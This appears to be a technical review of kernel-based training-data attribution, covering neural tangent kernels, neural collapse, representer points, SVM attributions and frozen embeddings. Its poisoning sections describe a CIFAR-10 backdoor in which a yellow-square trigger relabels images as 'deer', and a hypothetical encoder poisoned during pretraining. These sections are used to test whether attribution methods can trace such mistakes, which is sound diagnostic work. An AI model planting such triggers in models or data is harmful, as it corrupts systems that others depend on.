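*Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mahowald, Bell and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a model fitted to an NTK can approximate a network's logits. The network's outputs must change almost linearly with its parameters during training, a few eigenvalues must account for most of the kernel, and the training labels must vary mainly along the corresponding eigenvectors. A network that learns substantially new features violates the linearity condition, so a kernel model that is highly faithful to one network may not be faithful to another.

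Mahowald and colleagues mainly aim to reduce the computation and storage that the NTK requires. They replace the training set with a much smaller synthetic one, whose gradients cover most of the important directions, and estimate the kernel between two real images from their similarities to the synthetic ones. This cuts the number of gradient calculations by a factor of 20 to 100. Combined with projection, it reduces computing time and storage by a factor of up to about 100,000 on a medium-sized image task. They also keep a separate kernel for each class, whereas the trNTK sums over the classes.

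Mahowald and colleagues measure redundancy by the number of eigenvalues needed to reach a chosen share of their total. If a kernel has the eigenvalues 90, 9 and 1, two of them reach 99%. Dropping the third may not harm prediction, but it may make the kernel less faithful to the network, because a pattern that makes up 1% of the kernel can still determine which of two confident predictions the network is surer about. They report that their method preserves the kernel's structure and predictive performance, but a surrogate built from it would still need to be compared with the network's own outputs.

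## What the final layer discards, and the test on poisoned data

A classifier's final features only have to separate its classes. Engel and colleagues point out that most architectures narrow towards the last hidden layer, and that the details lost may be useless for classification but still useful for attribution. For example, a network can label every dog correctly even if its final features don't encode whether a dog is sitting. The conjugate kernel (CK) then can't pick out the training photos of sitting dogs when the test photo shows one.

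### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of this loss in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It develops when an image classifier keeps training after it has stopped making mistakes on the training set. The final features of all training examples in a class converge to one point, the class mean. The class means become equally distant from the average over all classes and from each other, and each class's output weights line up with the direction from that average to the class mean.

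These properties determine the limiting cosines. Let m₁ to m_C be the class means, measured from the overall average. Each has length L, and any two have the same cosine ρ. If the classes have equal numbers of examples, the means sum to zero, so

0 = |m₁ + … + m_C|² = C L² + C(C − 1) ρ L²

and ρ = −1/(C − 1). For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the cosine is 1 within a class and −1/9 between classes.

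The CK does not subtract the average, so its values don't have to approach −1/9. ResNet18's final features are averages of ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so its CK values can't be negative either. If each class activates only one feature of its own, with value 1, two examples from different classes have a cosine of 0. Subtracting the average, 0.1, from every feature changes the cosine to −1/9.

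Complete collapse would make a search for similar training images pointless. All 5,000 training images of dogs would have the same feature vector, so their CK similarity to any given test photo would be identical. A program searching for the five most similar images might simply return the first five in the file.

Individual attributions would be just as arbitrary, because moving weight from one training dog to another would not change the surrogate's outputs. The total for each class would still be meaningful if the class means, before subtracting the average, are linearly independent, because then only one set of class totals reproduces the output weights. An exact surrogate would still exist, since the output weights align with the class means and so lie in the span of the training features.

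A gradient kernel can still rank the dogs, because its contributions from the earlier layers can differ between dogs with identical final features.

### When collapse is partial

Features that have only partly collapsed can keep their ranking intact. Suppose three training cats have the features (10, 1), (10, 2) and (10, −3), and a test cat has (10, 1.4). The second column shows the cosines after training has shrunk every second entry to a tenth of its size:

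| Training cat | Cosine before shrinking | Cosine after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 0.9992 | 0.999992 |
| (10, 2) | 0.9983 | 0.999982 |
| (10, −3) | 0.909 | 0.99903 |

All three cosines are now close to 1, but their order is the same. Uniform shrinking preserves the order unless rounding erases it. If the differences within a class are about one ten-thousandth of the vectors' length, the cosines differ by around 10⁻⁸. Single precision can't reliably separate them, because its values just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. An analyst can avoid this by subtracting the class mean first and comparing what is left.

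Uneven shrinking does more damage, because if training reduces the feature for pose much more than the feature for fur colour, the nearest dogs will match in colour. You can't tell from a list of cosines near 1 whether this has happened.

Engel and colleagues expect complete collapse in a network trained to convergence, but one of their observations suggests that ResNet18 had not fully collapsed. Many of the training images that the CK ranked highest also ranked highest under the projected pseudo-NTK (pNTK), which uses the gradient of the sum of the logits. If the CK's ranking had been arbitrary, the two kernels would have shared very few top-ranked images.

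They did not expect this overlap, but the softmax loss may explain it. The gradient of the loss with respect to a class's output weights is the final features times the difference between that class's predicted probability and its target. These differences sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient steps leave the sum of the classes' output weights unchanged, and weight decay shrinks it. When that sum is close to zero, the pNTK is close to the CK.

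Language models can't collapse completely if we treat each possible next token as a class. Two passages might both be followed by "the", even though it was almost certain after the first and just one of many possibilities after the second. The model needs different final features for the two passages to predict both well, because identical features produce identical probabilities for every token. The class means can't be equally spaced either, because C equally spaced means take up C − 1 dimensions. BERT-base, for example, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens but only 768 final features.

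A pretrained encoder's original training task affects which distinctions its features keep. If the labels separate only dogs from cats, training does not require the network to keep breeds apart. Complete collapse would erase the differences between breeds, and a new output layer could not recover them. Training on breed labels would keep the breeds separate.

### What the nearest images look like

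Engel and colleagues used eleven test photos in the five-image comparison where the embedding kernel (Em) matched pink backgrounds. They conclude from this comparison that the trace NTK (trNTK) is more sensitive than the CK to conceptual similarities, such as pose and composition, and believe neural collapse explains the difference.

For a photo of a dog looking right, most of the trNTK's matches were white-furred animals looking left. For a photo of a bird on a wire that crossed the picture diagonally, many of the matches had a similar diagonal, even when they belonged to other classes. ResNet18 misclassified the bird as a plane.

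For two more misclassified images, the trNTK's matches appear to explain the mistake. The network classified a photo of a person sitting on the nose of a plane as a horse, and many of the matches showed people riding horses. It classified a car on a raised platform as a bird, and many of the matches showed large birds with round black bodies and thin legs. These matches suggest hypotheses that an analyst could test, for instance by removing the person from the plane photo and checking whether the network still predicts "horse".

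The other results are less informative. For three of the six misclassified photos, the matches were so varied that Engel and colleagues suspected a weakness in this kind of display. For a silver car, the matches seemed to be different crops of one photo, which almost any similarity measure would find. For a photo of a flying bird, several kernels found birds flying in a similar way, so the trNTK had no clear advantage.

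Engel and colleagues acknowledge that any explanation drawn from these pictures is open to interpretation. People can easily see a shared pose in two photos that have already been presented as a match. A better test would ask people to rate the matches without knowing which kernel produced them, and would include random images of the predicted class. If neural collapse had made the CK's matches arbitrary, people would rate them no higher than the random images.

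### A test with a known cause

Data poisoning allows a more objective test. Engel and colleagues used a version of CIFAR-10 in which a tenth of the training images had a yellow square added and their label changed to "deer". A convolutional network with about 820,000 parameters trained on this data classified nearly every test image with a yellow square as a deer. Because the cause of these mistakes is known, a useful similarity measure should pick out the poisoned training images when given a poisoned test image.

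For each test image, Engel and colleagues found the five most similar training images under each kernel. They flagged the test image as poisoned if at least three of the five were. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned images that the rule flags. They also fitted a kernel linear surrogate for each kernel and compared it with the network. Accuracy differences are in percentage points, and negative where the surrogate does worse:

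| Kernel | Precision | Recall | Rank correlation, poisoned images | Accuracy difference, clean images | Accuracy difference, poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trNTK | 99.99% | 100.00% | 0.569 | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Unnormalized trNTK | 99.99% | 99.97% | 0.125 | +0.87 | +0.13 |
| Projected trNTK | 99.99% | 99.97% | 0.418 | +0.09 | +1.3 |
| Projected pNTK | 99.99% | 100.00% | 0.665 | +0.07 | −1.3 |
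| Em | 99.71% | 100.00% | 0.261 | −2.73 | −13.98 |
| CK | 1.65% | 50.61% | 0.454 | −3.50 | −81.25 |

Five of the six kernels pass almost perfectly, so the test doesn't show which of those five is best. It may also be too easy, because a yellow square is conspicuous and a kernel could pass by responding to it without reflecting how the network used it. Running the same test with raw-pixel similarity would show how much of the success depends on the network.

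The rule also needs a list of the poisoned training images, so it can trace a mistake after someone has discovered the poisoning, but it can't discover the poisoning.

A kernel can find the right neighbours and still produce an unfaithful surrogate. Em flags every poisoned image, but its surrogate is 14 percentage points less accurate on those images than the network. The unnormalized trNTK flags them with nearly perfect precision and recall, but its surrogate ranks them by confidence in an order almost unrelated to the network's.

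### An impossible pair of figures

The CK's precision and recall can't both be right. There were 10,000 clean test images and 10,000 copies with yellow squares. A recall of 50.61% means that the rule flagged 5,061 of the poisoned copies. For these to make up only 1.65% of the flagged images, the rule would have had to flag about 307,000 images, when there were only 20,000. Even if it had flagged every clean image, the precision would be

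5,061 / (5,061 + 10,000) = 33.6%

Engel and colleagues define precision using rates instead of counts, which leads to the same minimum for test sets of any size.

The two numbers may be in the wrong columns, though this is a guess from the arithmetic. A precision of 50.61% and a recall of 1.65% are possible together, and would mean that the rule flagged 165 poisoned images and about 161 clean ones. Every other kernel scores above 99.7% in both columns, so those rows would also be consistent if the column headings were exchanged. Georgiev and colleagues' description of the released code covers the software for computing kernels and does not show whether the numbers were swapped. Engel and colleagues comment only that all the kernels except the CK perform comparably.

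The CK would fail the test on this reading too, because a flag would be almost no help in telling whether an image was poisoned. The flagging rates would also be close to chance. If each neighbour independently had a 10% probability of being poisoned, at least three of the five would be poisoned for 0.86% of test images. Raising that probability to about 12.6% would be enough to bring the rate to 1.65%.

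Complete neural collapse would make the test fail differently. About 5,000 poisoned images and 4,500 clean ones were labelled "deer" in training. If all their final features had converged to one point, the five neighbours of a poisoned test image would be a random sample of these 9,500. At least three would be poisoned, and the rule would flag the image, about 55% of the time. The rule would also flag about 55% of the clean images that the network classified as deer, which make up roughly a tenth of the clean set. Its precision would therefore be about 91%.

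That recall is close to the printed 50.61%, but the precision is far from both printed numbers. A program that broke exact ties in a fixed order would return the same five images for every deer, so it would flag every deer or none. Unless the program did this, collapse fits neither the printed figures nor the exchanged ones. If the figures were exchanged, the poisoned test images were not even close to the poisoned training images, although the network gave both the same label.

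### Why the surrogate missed the yellow square

The CK surrogate was 81 points less accurate than the network on poisoned images, and this accuracy must be measured against the false label, "deer". Against the true labels, a network that classified nearly everything as a deer would score only about 10%, so no surrogate could score 81 points lower. The projected trNTK's surrogate was 1.3 points more accurate than the network, so the network scored at most about 98.7%. The CK surrogate therefore classified at most about 17.5% of the poisoned images as deer, while the network classified nearly all of them as deer.

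When the yellow square changes the prediction, the final features must contain some trace of it, because they are the output layer's only input. If the network classifies a photo as a car, and the same photo with the square as a deer, the two versions must have different final features. Earlier layers may hold more detail about the square.

A second explanation is that the trace is there but too small to affect which images are nearest. Suppose the final features record how car-like a photo is, one visual detail, and the square. The deer logit is 20 times the third feature, and the car logit is the first:

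| Photo | Final features | Car logit | Deer logit | Cosine with the test photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned test car | (10, 3, 1) | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Clean training car | (10, 3, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0.995 |
| Poisoned training car | (10, −3, 1) | 10 | 20 | 0.84 |

The output layer puts a large weight on the square, so the network classifies both poisoned photos as deer. The cosine doesn't use the output weights, and the clean car is the nearest neighbour because the visual detail varies more than the square. If real features behaved like this, about a tenth of a poisoned car's neighbours would be poisoned, which roughly matches the exchanged figures. But then the poisoned training photos would have stayed close to photos of their original class instead of collapsing towards the deer.

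The third explanation is that the CK surrogate was poorly fitted. An exact CK surrogate would have classified these images as the network did, so the final features don't make an 81-point loss unavoidable. A weak trace of the square would be slow to learn by gradient steps, so it could harm both the neighbour search and the surrogate. On clean images, too, the CK surrogate lost more accuracy than any other surrogate.

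The rank correlation of 0.454 on poisoned images is compatible with a surrogate whose deer logit is consistently too low. It is weak evidence about whether the surrogate detects the square, because every image in this set has one.

A mistake in computing the test features would produce similar results. If the CK calculation had used the test images without their squares, the surrogate would have classified most of them by their true class, and about a tenth would have been deer. The rule would also have flagged the supposedly poisoned images as often as the clean ones, which nearly matches the exchanged figures. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

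A few quick checks would separate these possibilities. Applying the network's output layer to the saved features should reproduce its logits, and if it does not, the features are wrong. An analyst could next check the surrogate's accuracy on the poisoned training images. A surrogate that ignored the square would mislabel about 4,500 of them, whereas a high score would mean it had learned the association and failed only on new images. Solving for the surrogate's weights from the output layer would then show how many of the 81 points come from normalization and fitting. For the neighbour search, the analyst could compare the distance between versions of a photo with and without the square to the typical distance between two photos of the same class.

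## Frozen embeddings, where the last-layer kernel is exact

Many classifiers use a pretrained network as a frozen embedding. The network's parameters stay fixed, and a developer trains only a new output layer on its features. In such a classifier, the conjugate kernel (CK) is the tangent kernel, so it describes both the training and the trained model exactly.

### What freezing changes

The logit for class c is w_c · h(x) + b_c, and only the weights w_c and the biases b_c can change. The gradient of this logit is h(x) with respect to w_c, 1 with respect to b_c, and 0 with respect to the other classes' weights and biases. For two inputs, the C × C matrix of tangent-kernel values therefore has the CK in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, and the trace NTK reduces to the normalized CK.

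The features h(x) don't depend on any trainable parameter, so this kernel stays constant during training. The logits are also linear in the trainable parameters, so a gradient step of any size changes them by exactly the amount the kernel predicts.

The two-parameter network f(x) = v relu(ux), with u = 1 and v = 3, shows the difference between freezing the embedding and training it. A gradient step of size 0.5 that raises the output for input 1 adds 0.5 to v. If u is frozen, the output for input 2 rises from 6 to 7, which is 0.5 times the CK value of 2. If u also trains, it moves from 1 to 2.5, and the output rises by 11.5 to 3.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 17.5. The full tangent kernel predicts a rise of 0.5 × 20 = 10.

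With frozen features, the tangent kernel stays constant during training even if the layer has only two units, whereas training all the layers keeps it constant only in the limit of infinite width.

An exact surrogate requires the output weights to lie in the span of the training features, and freezing also makes this easier to satisfy. With the softmax loss, each gradient step adds a multiple of every training point's fixed feature vector to w_c, so weights that start at zero stay in the span. If the weights start at random values, their component outside the span never changes, and the kernel sum has to include the starting logits.

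### Weights from an L2 penalty

Adding up the gradient steps gives each training point a weight, but that weight depends on the whole course of training. Yeh and colleagues derive weights that depend only on the finished model. They add an L2 penalty, which is p times the sum of the squared output weights, to the average loss over the n training points. At a minimum, the gradient with respect to w_c is zero:

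(1/n) Σ (q_i − y_i) h(x_i) + 2p w_c = 0

Here y_i is 1 if training point i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise, and q_i is the probability that the model gives to class c for that point. Solving for w_c and multiplying by h(x) gives the logit:

w_c · h(x) = Σ [(y_i − q_i) / (2pn)] ⟨h(x_i), h(x)⟩

This is the representer formula, and the fraction in brackets is the representer weight. An analyst can include a bias by using the CK with the extra 1, which applies the same penalty to the bias.

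Suppose there are 1,000 training points and p = 0.01, so that 2pn = 20. The table shows the contributions of three training points that each have a kernel value of 40 with the new input:

| Training point | y | q | Weight | Contribution to logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the class, fitted well | 1 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| In the class, fitted poorly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 1.0 |
| In another class | 0 | 0.3 | −0.015 | −0.6 |

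The three points are equally similar to the new input, but the poorly fitted one contributes five times as much as the well-fitted one because points that are harder to classify get larger weights.

The sign of a weight depends only on the label. If the kernel values are never negative, as with ReLU features, every training point in a class supports that class and every other training point opposes it. The top supporting examples for a prediction then always have the predicted label, so this agreement is not evidence that the explanation is good.

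Yeh and colleagues also used the weights to find labeling errors. They flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset of car and horse photos, then checked the training points in order of the size of each point's weight for its own label. This found as many wrong labels as influence functions did. But that weight is (1 − q)/(2pn), so ordering the points by it is the same as ordering them by loss. This ordering doesn't depend on the kernel, so the result is not evidence about similarity.

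The formula is accurate only if the optimizer gets very close to the minimum. If it stops while the gradient for w_c is still g, the weighted sum differs from the logit by g · h(x)/(2p), and with p = 0.001 the factor 1/(2p) is 500. Yeh and colleagues therefore finish the fit with a more precise method, such as gradient descent with a line search. The penalized loss has a single minimum, so any sufficiently precise optimizer works unless it changes the penalty. AdamW, for example, shrinks the weights in a separate step, so its stopping point generally doesn't satisfy the formula.

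In Yeh and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the method took about 7 seconds to fit the output layer and then 0.1 seconds per test image, compared with 267 seconds per test image for influence functions.

### The exact effect of deleting a point

A representer weight is a training point's coefficient in the finished sum. It doesn't measure the effect of removing the point, because refitting would give the remaining points new weights. For ridge regression, which fits numerical targets with a squared loss and an L2 penalty, this effect has an exact formula.

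Let the model minimize Σ (y_i − w · h(x_i))² + μ|w|², and let K be the Gram matrix of the training points. The kernel weights are

a = M y, where M = (K + μI)⁻¹

and I is the identity matrix. Each weight a_i is the model's error on that point, target minus prediction, divided by μ. The prediction at x is also a weighted sum of the targets, Σ s_i(x) y_i, where s_i(x) is entry i of M times the list of kernel values between x and the training points.

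Now delete point i, refit the model, and call the refitted model's prediction for the deleted point ŷ. If we put the point back with ŷ as its target, the refitted model already fits it perfectly and remains the best fit. Deleting the point therefore has the same effect as changing its target from y_i to ŷ. With the new target, the point's error is zero, so its weight must be zero too:

a_i + M_ii (ŷ − y_i) = 0

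This gives ŷ − y_i = −a_i / M_ii, and the prediction at x changes by

−s_i(x) a_i / M_ii

The attribution of the same point is a_i k(x, x_i). The deletion formula also contains the weight a_i, but in place of the kernel value it has a quantity that depends on all the training points.

Let training points A and B both have the features (2, 0), let C have (0, 1), and let all three have the target 1. With μ = 1, the fitted weights are w = (4/9, 1/2). For a new input with features (2, 1), the prediction is 1.39, and the points compare as follows:

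| Training point | Kernel value | Cosine | Attribution | Change if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.89 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| B | 4 | 0.89 | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| C | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

A and B are the most similar to the new input by either measure, but deleting C changes the prediction more than five times as much as deleting either of them. If A is deleted, B's weight rises from 1/9 to 1/5 and makes up for most of the loss, but no other point can replace C. Deleting both A and B lowers the prediction by 0.89, ten times the effect of deleting one of them, so deleting points one at a time can make a group of near-duplicates look unimportant.

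Inverting K + μI is impractical for 50,000 training points, but the same numbers follow from a matrix with one row per feature. If H holds the training features and G = HᵀH + μI, then

s_i(x) = ⟨h(x_i), G⁻¹ h(x)⟩ and M_ii = (1 − s_i(x_i)) / μ

With 512 features, G has only 512 rows.

The softmax loss has no such closed formula. However, with a frozen embedding, the penalty makes the loss strictly convex in the output weights, so the assumptions behind Koh and Liang's influence estimate hold, although deep networks violate them. An analyst can also delete the point and retrain the output layer, which is usually quick.

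### Objections to representer points

If a network wasn't trained with the penalty that the representer formula requires, the analyst has to refit its output layer, and the formula then explains the refitted model instead of the original. Yeh and colleagues address this by fitting the new layer to the original network's outputs instead of the labels. On CIFAR-10, the refitted outputs had a Pearson correlation of almost 1 with the original ones, but two accurate classifiers can reach that value without being closely related.

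*Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) shows that the choice of penalty still matters. The paper explains one CIFAR-10 test image with four penalties between 0.00001 and 0.1. None of the top three training images under the smallest penalty were in the top three under any other penalty.

The ranking in the ridge example also depends on the penalty μ. With μ = 1, C has the largest attribution, 0.50 compared with 0.44 for A. With μ = 10, A has 0.22 and C has 0.09. The two penalties produce different models, and each ranking is correct for its model.

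With a frozen embedding, the developer can include the penalty when first training the output layer. The model then needs no refitting, so the explanation describes the model in use. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, suggests that representer points could count as an intrinsic method, one built into the model, because they depend on a regularized last layer. The objection still applies to a network trained without the penalty.

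Sui and colleagues also object that the explanations repeat across test images. For four test images with the same predicted class, the method returned the same three training images in the same order.

This follows from the representer formula, whose weights don't depend on the test image. A training point with q = 0.5 has 50 times the weight of one with q = 0.99, so the well-fitted point can rank higher only if its kernel value is more than 50 times as large. Within a class, kernel values vary much less than that, especially after neural collapse, so the same few poorly fitted points rank highest every time.

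The repetition therefore accurately describes the penalized model, but it doesn't usefully explain why the model classified a particular image as it did. An analyst can instead compare two test inputs x and x′. Training point i contributes a_i ⟨h(x_i), h(x) − h(x′)⟩ to the difference between their logits, so whatever the inputs' features have in common cancels.

### The local Jacobian alternative

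Sui and colleagues propose a method that leaves the trained output layer as it is. They assume that its weights w are close to a minimum of the loss, take one small step uphill to nearby weights w*, and approximate the way back:

w ≈ w* − (1/n) Σ Q⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on training point i at w*, and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by h(x) splits the logit into one term per training point:

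(1/n) w* · h(x) − (1/n) (Q⁻¹ g_i) · h(x)

In their tests, the four images that had shared an explanation each received a different one. The top three images for one test image stayed the same when the size of the uphill step varied by a factor of 20. When they deliberately mislabeled 20–30% of the training data, the new method found up to 3% more of the errors than representer points did.

These results support the claim that the explanations are stable and vary between inputs, but that variation doesn't necessarily make them more correct. The split of the logit also doesn't show where the logit came from. Its first part is the same for every training point, and over all n points it adds up to w* · h(x). If the small step lowers the logit from 5.00 to 4.98, the method divides 4.98 equally among the training points and uses the individual terms only for the remaining 0.02. Those terms can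 be much larger than 0.02 and cancel, so they can still rank the training points.

In Sui and colleagues' result, the matrix Q⁻¹ stands between the two feature vectors, as G⁻¹ does in the ridge formula. The individual terms are therefore not strictly multiples of the CK, although Sui and colleagues write the result as a weight times the CK. The terms are closer to influence estimates, and Sui and colleagues note the resemblance.

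### Sparse weights from a support vector machine

With a softmax loss, every training point keeps some weight because q never reaches exactly 0 or 1. *DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) sets most of the weights to zero by replacing the output layer with a support vector machine (SVM). The SVM is trained to score each training point's correct class at least 1 higher than any other class, and its loss counts only the shortfalls. If the correct class leads by 1.7, the shortfall is zero and so is the training point's weight. With two classes and the softmax loss, the same lead gives q = 0.85 and a weight of 0.15/(2pn).

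The class scores are still weighted sums of CK values, so the attributions have the same form as before. A constant sets how heavily shortfalls are penalized and controls how many weights are zero. With this constant at 0.1 on a dataset of animal photos, about 0.1% of the training images accounted for all of the attribution. So attributions need not be spread evenly, as they were in Engel and colleagues' surrogates.

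Yolcu and colleagues compared nine attribution methods on seven tests, some of which produce two measurements, using three image classifiers and 2,000 test images for each. The SVM method, with its constant chosen separately for each test, placed in the top three on all nine measurements for CIFAR-10 and on eight of nine for the animal photos. Choosing the constant this way favors the method, since no single value was best for every test. Detecting misleading shortcuts in the training data worked better with many nonzero weights, while selecting a small representative training set worked better with few.

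One of the perfect scores, for whether the top training images belong to the predicted class, was also guaranteed. An SVM gives positive weights for a class only to that class's own training points, so with nonnegative features the top images must come from that class. The perfect score for finding shortcuts is more impressive, because representer points, which have the same guarantee, scored only 0.2 on that test.

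Explaining a test image took 0.2 to 4 milliseconds, which was 4,000 to 11,000 times faster than the most efficient version of influence functions. Once the features are stored, an explanation needs only inner products between short vectors. With preparation time included, the method was 175 to 520 times faster.

Yolcu and colleagues also prove a theorem that equates a training point's attribution with its influence, meaning the change in the score when the point's share of the loss falls slightly. The theorem excludes points on the margin, where the correct class leads by exactly 1. A small example shows that this exclusion is too narrow.

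Suppose the training set has one cat photo with the single feature 1 and one dog photo with the feature −0.5, and the constant is 0.5. The fitted SVM has the weight 0.5 for "cat" and −0.5 for "dog", so the cat photo lies on the margin and the dog photo inside it. A new photo with the feature 1 gets a cat score of 0.5, and each training photo contributes 0.25. But removing the dog photo leaves both class weights unchanged, because the cat photo's coefficient doubles. The dog photo therefore has no influence on the score, although half the score is attributed to it. The theorem therefore also requires every other training point to be off the margin, which is rarely true of a fitted SVM.

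An SVM that replaces an existing output layer is a surrogate, so its faithfulness needs testing. Yolcu and colleagues report that the SVM was highly similar to the original networks in output weights, logits and predicted classes. When they instead set the smallest representer weights to zero until as few remained as in the SVM, similarity fell sharply on two of the three datasets. Sparse attributions therefore work better when the fitting produces them than when an analyst shortens a longer list. With a frozen embedding, a developer can avoid the question of faithfulness by using the SVM as the classifier.

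The second half of *DualXDA* traces each attribution back to pixels in both the training image and the test image. In one example, a network correctly classified a photo of a wolf, but the wolf's eyes and snout counted against "wolf". The attributions traced this to training photos of foxes with similar faces. A list of similar images would have included the foxes but not shown which part of the picture mattered.

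### What freezing costs in accuracy

Qadeer and colleagues tested frozen embeddings on three pretrained language models. The task was to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 359 tweets that people had labeled by hand. They either trained a logistic regression classifier on the frozen final features, or attached a new output layer and trained every layer. They also tried QLoRA, which trains small additions to a compressed copy of the model. Each result is the average test accuracy over 30 repetitions:

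| Model | Frozen features | Full fine-tuning | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 86.7% | 88.8% |
| Llama-2 7B | 87.4% | 90.5% | 87.7% |
| Falcon 7B | 88.9% | 91.8% | 93.6% |

For GPT-2, the difference between frozen features and full fine-tuning is smaller than the standard error of either result. The two larger models make about a third more mistakes when frozen, though Qadeer and colleagues point out that all three frozen models reach at least 96% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. With frozen features, an epoch of training takes about 9 seconds instead of more than 100 and uses about a quarter of the memory.

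Retraining the output layer also helped after full fine-tuning. After each epoch of fine-tuning, Qadeer and colleagues froze the features and trained only the last layer for ten more epochs. On average, this gave higher test accuracy than the fine-tuned model had before the retraining. An analyst could use this step to give a fine-tuned model an output layer with exact representer weights, though the data would also have shaped the features.

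The experiment measures accuracy and computation but doesn't test explanations. Explanations would be unusually well defined in this setting, though, because GPT-2 has at least 768 final features, more than the number of tweets. If the tweets' feature vectors are linearly independent, only one set of kernel weights reproduces the output layer, which removes the ambiguity that affects attributions for large datasets.

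### When every layer trains

Engel and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of their BERT models, so the weak rank correlation they found for the CK is not evidence about how well it explains a frozen model.

A tangent kernel computed at the pretrained weights can still describe full fine-tuning fairly well if the weights move only a little. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions. Each training step must change the outputs almost linearly, and the gradients must stay close to their values before fine-tuning. A frozen embedding meets both conditions exactly. The two-parameter network with u unfrozen breaks both, because one step of size 0.5 changes the gradient for input 2 from (2, 6) to (5, 7).

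Whether a language model comes close to meeting these conditions depends on how the developer sets up the task. The developer can add a new output layer with random weights, or add a prompt, such as "It was" followed by a blank, and compare the model's existing logits for "great" and "terrible". Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning with a prompt can behave like a kernel method if the model is wide enough and pretraining has nearly solved the task already. If the model already assigns the right word a probability of 98%, fine-tuning has an error of 0.02 to correct. With a random output layer for two classes, the error starts near 0.5, and using a wider pretrained model doesn't reduce it.

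Their experiments on 14 language tasks mostly fit this account. Kernel predictors performed well only with a meaningful prompt, and in those cases the kernel often described the course of fine-tuning too. Since this may not hold for a particular model, an analyst should check by comparing the model's gradients before and after fine-tuning.

The appropriate kernel also depends on the optimizer. Most developers fine-tune language models with Adam, which early in training behaves as if it used only the signs of the gradient's entries. Malladi and colleagues show that the matching kernel is then ⟨∇f(x), sign ∇f(x′)⟩, where x′ is the training input. This function isn't symmetric. For two inputs with gradients (3, 1) and (1, 1), it equals 4 if the second is the training input and 2 if the first is. It is therefore not an inner product of the two inputs' feature vectors. Malladi and colleagues also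 use a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients.

Later work treats the linear description as something to verify or enforce. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes that the proof covers infinitely wide networks with random starting weights, while the support for pretrained language models is empirical. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights can keep fine-tuning in the linear range, which gives developers an option between freezing the features and letting them change freely. The tangent kernel then describes the model approximately, and computing it still requires gradients from every layer.

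*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) uses kernel regression, with the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights, to estimate Shapley values, which average a training example's contribution over many subsets of the data. The regression predicts the result for each subset without another round of fine-tuning. The scores depend on how closely the regression matches real fine-tuning, and similar accuracy doesn't establish a close match. For a ridge regression on frozen features, the same calculation would use the actual model rather than an approximation.

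### What the exact explanation leaves out

Even with a frozen embedding, the kernel sum covers only the training data for the new task. The GPT-2 classifier's logit for a tweet splits exactly into contributions from the labeled training tweets. No term represents GPT-2's pretraining text, although two tweets have similar features because of what GPT-2 learned from that text. The deletion formula has the same limit because it removes a labeled tweet but leaves h(x) unchanged.

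Suppose someone poisoned an image encoder during pretraining, so that adding a yellow square to any photo moves its features towards those of deer. A developer then freezes the encoder and trains an output layer on clean, correctly labeled photos. The classifier labels a photo of a car with a yellow square as a deer, and the representer formula attributes the deer logit mainly to ordinary photos of deer. Each contribution is correct, and deleting those photos might change the prediction. But the cause of the mistake is in the pretraining data, so an analyst who inspected the deer photos would find nothing wrong with them.

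## Whether similar examples are the ones that influenced the prediction

With the poisoned encoder, a correct kernel sum pointed to the wrong data. An explanation such as "a cat, because these training photos of cats are similar" relies on four claims:

1. The network represents the photos as alike.
2. What the photos have in common leads the network to predict "cat".
3. The network learned to respond this way from these training photos.
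4. Without them, the prediction would have been different.

A kernel value is evidence for the first claim. The other claims need separate evidence, especially when the training data also shaped the features that the kernel compares.

### A duplicate training image

Suppose a test photo of a cat is an exact copy of a training photo, so their normalized kernel value is 1. If the network learned to recognize cats from thousands of other photos, removing the copy from the training set may not change the prediction.

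*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a small ridge regression in which similarity and influence agree. The inputs have two features, and the target is their sum. One training point is (0, c), and all the others have a second feature of zero. If the test point is also (0, c), the model predicts c³/(c² + λ), where λ is the strength of the L2 penalty. The whole prediction comes from the matching training point, so removing that point makes the prediction zero.

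The agreement ends when the training set contains further copies of that point, like the duplicates A and B in the earlier ridge regression. With c = 2 and λ = 1, the results are:

| Copies in the training set | Cosine with the test point | Prediction | Attribution per copy | Change if one copy is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 | −1.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.78 | 0.89 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.95 | 0.20 | −0.005 |

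The similarity is the same in every row, but the effect of removing one copy falls by a factor of about 300. Removing all ten copies would still lower the prediction to zero.

An example's influence also depends on which change to the training set we consider. If the training set has neither of two copies, adding the first raises the prediction by 1.60 and adding the second raises it by another 0.18. Each copy's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.89, which is also its attribution. An attribution can therefore be a reasonable way to divide credit even when it differs greatly from the effect of a single deletion.

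### Influence without similarity

When training also changes the hidden layers, an example can affect a prediction without resembling the input. Suppose a network has final features h(x) = s x, where s is a single trainable number, and output v · h(x), with s = 1 and v = (3, 2). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a conjugate kernel (CK) value of 0. A gradient step of size 0.01 that raises the output for the first input adds 0.03 to s, so the output for the second rises from 2 to 1.03 × 2 = 2.06.

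Neural networks use the same early layers for all inputs. Training photos of striped shirts might help form edge detectors that the network later uses to recognize zebras. But a search for photos whose final-layer features resemble those of a zebra photo would not find the shirts.
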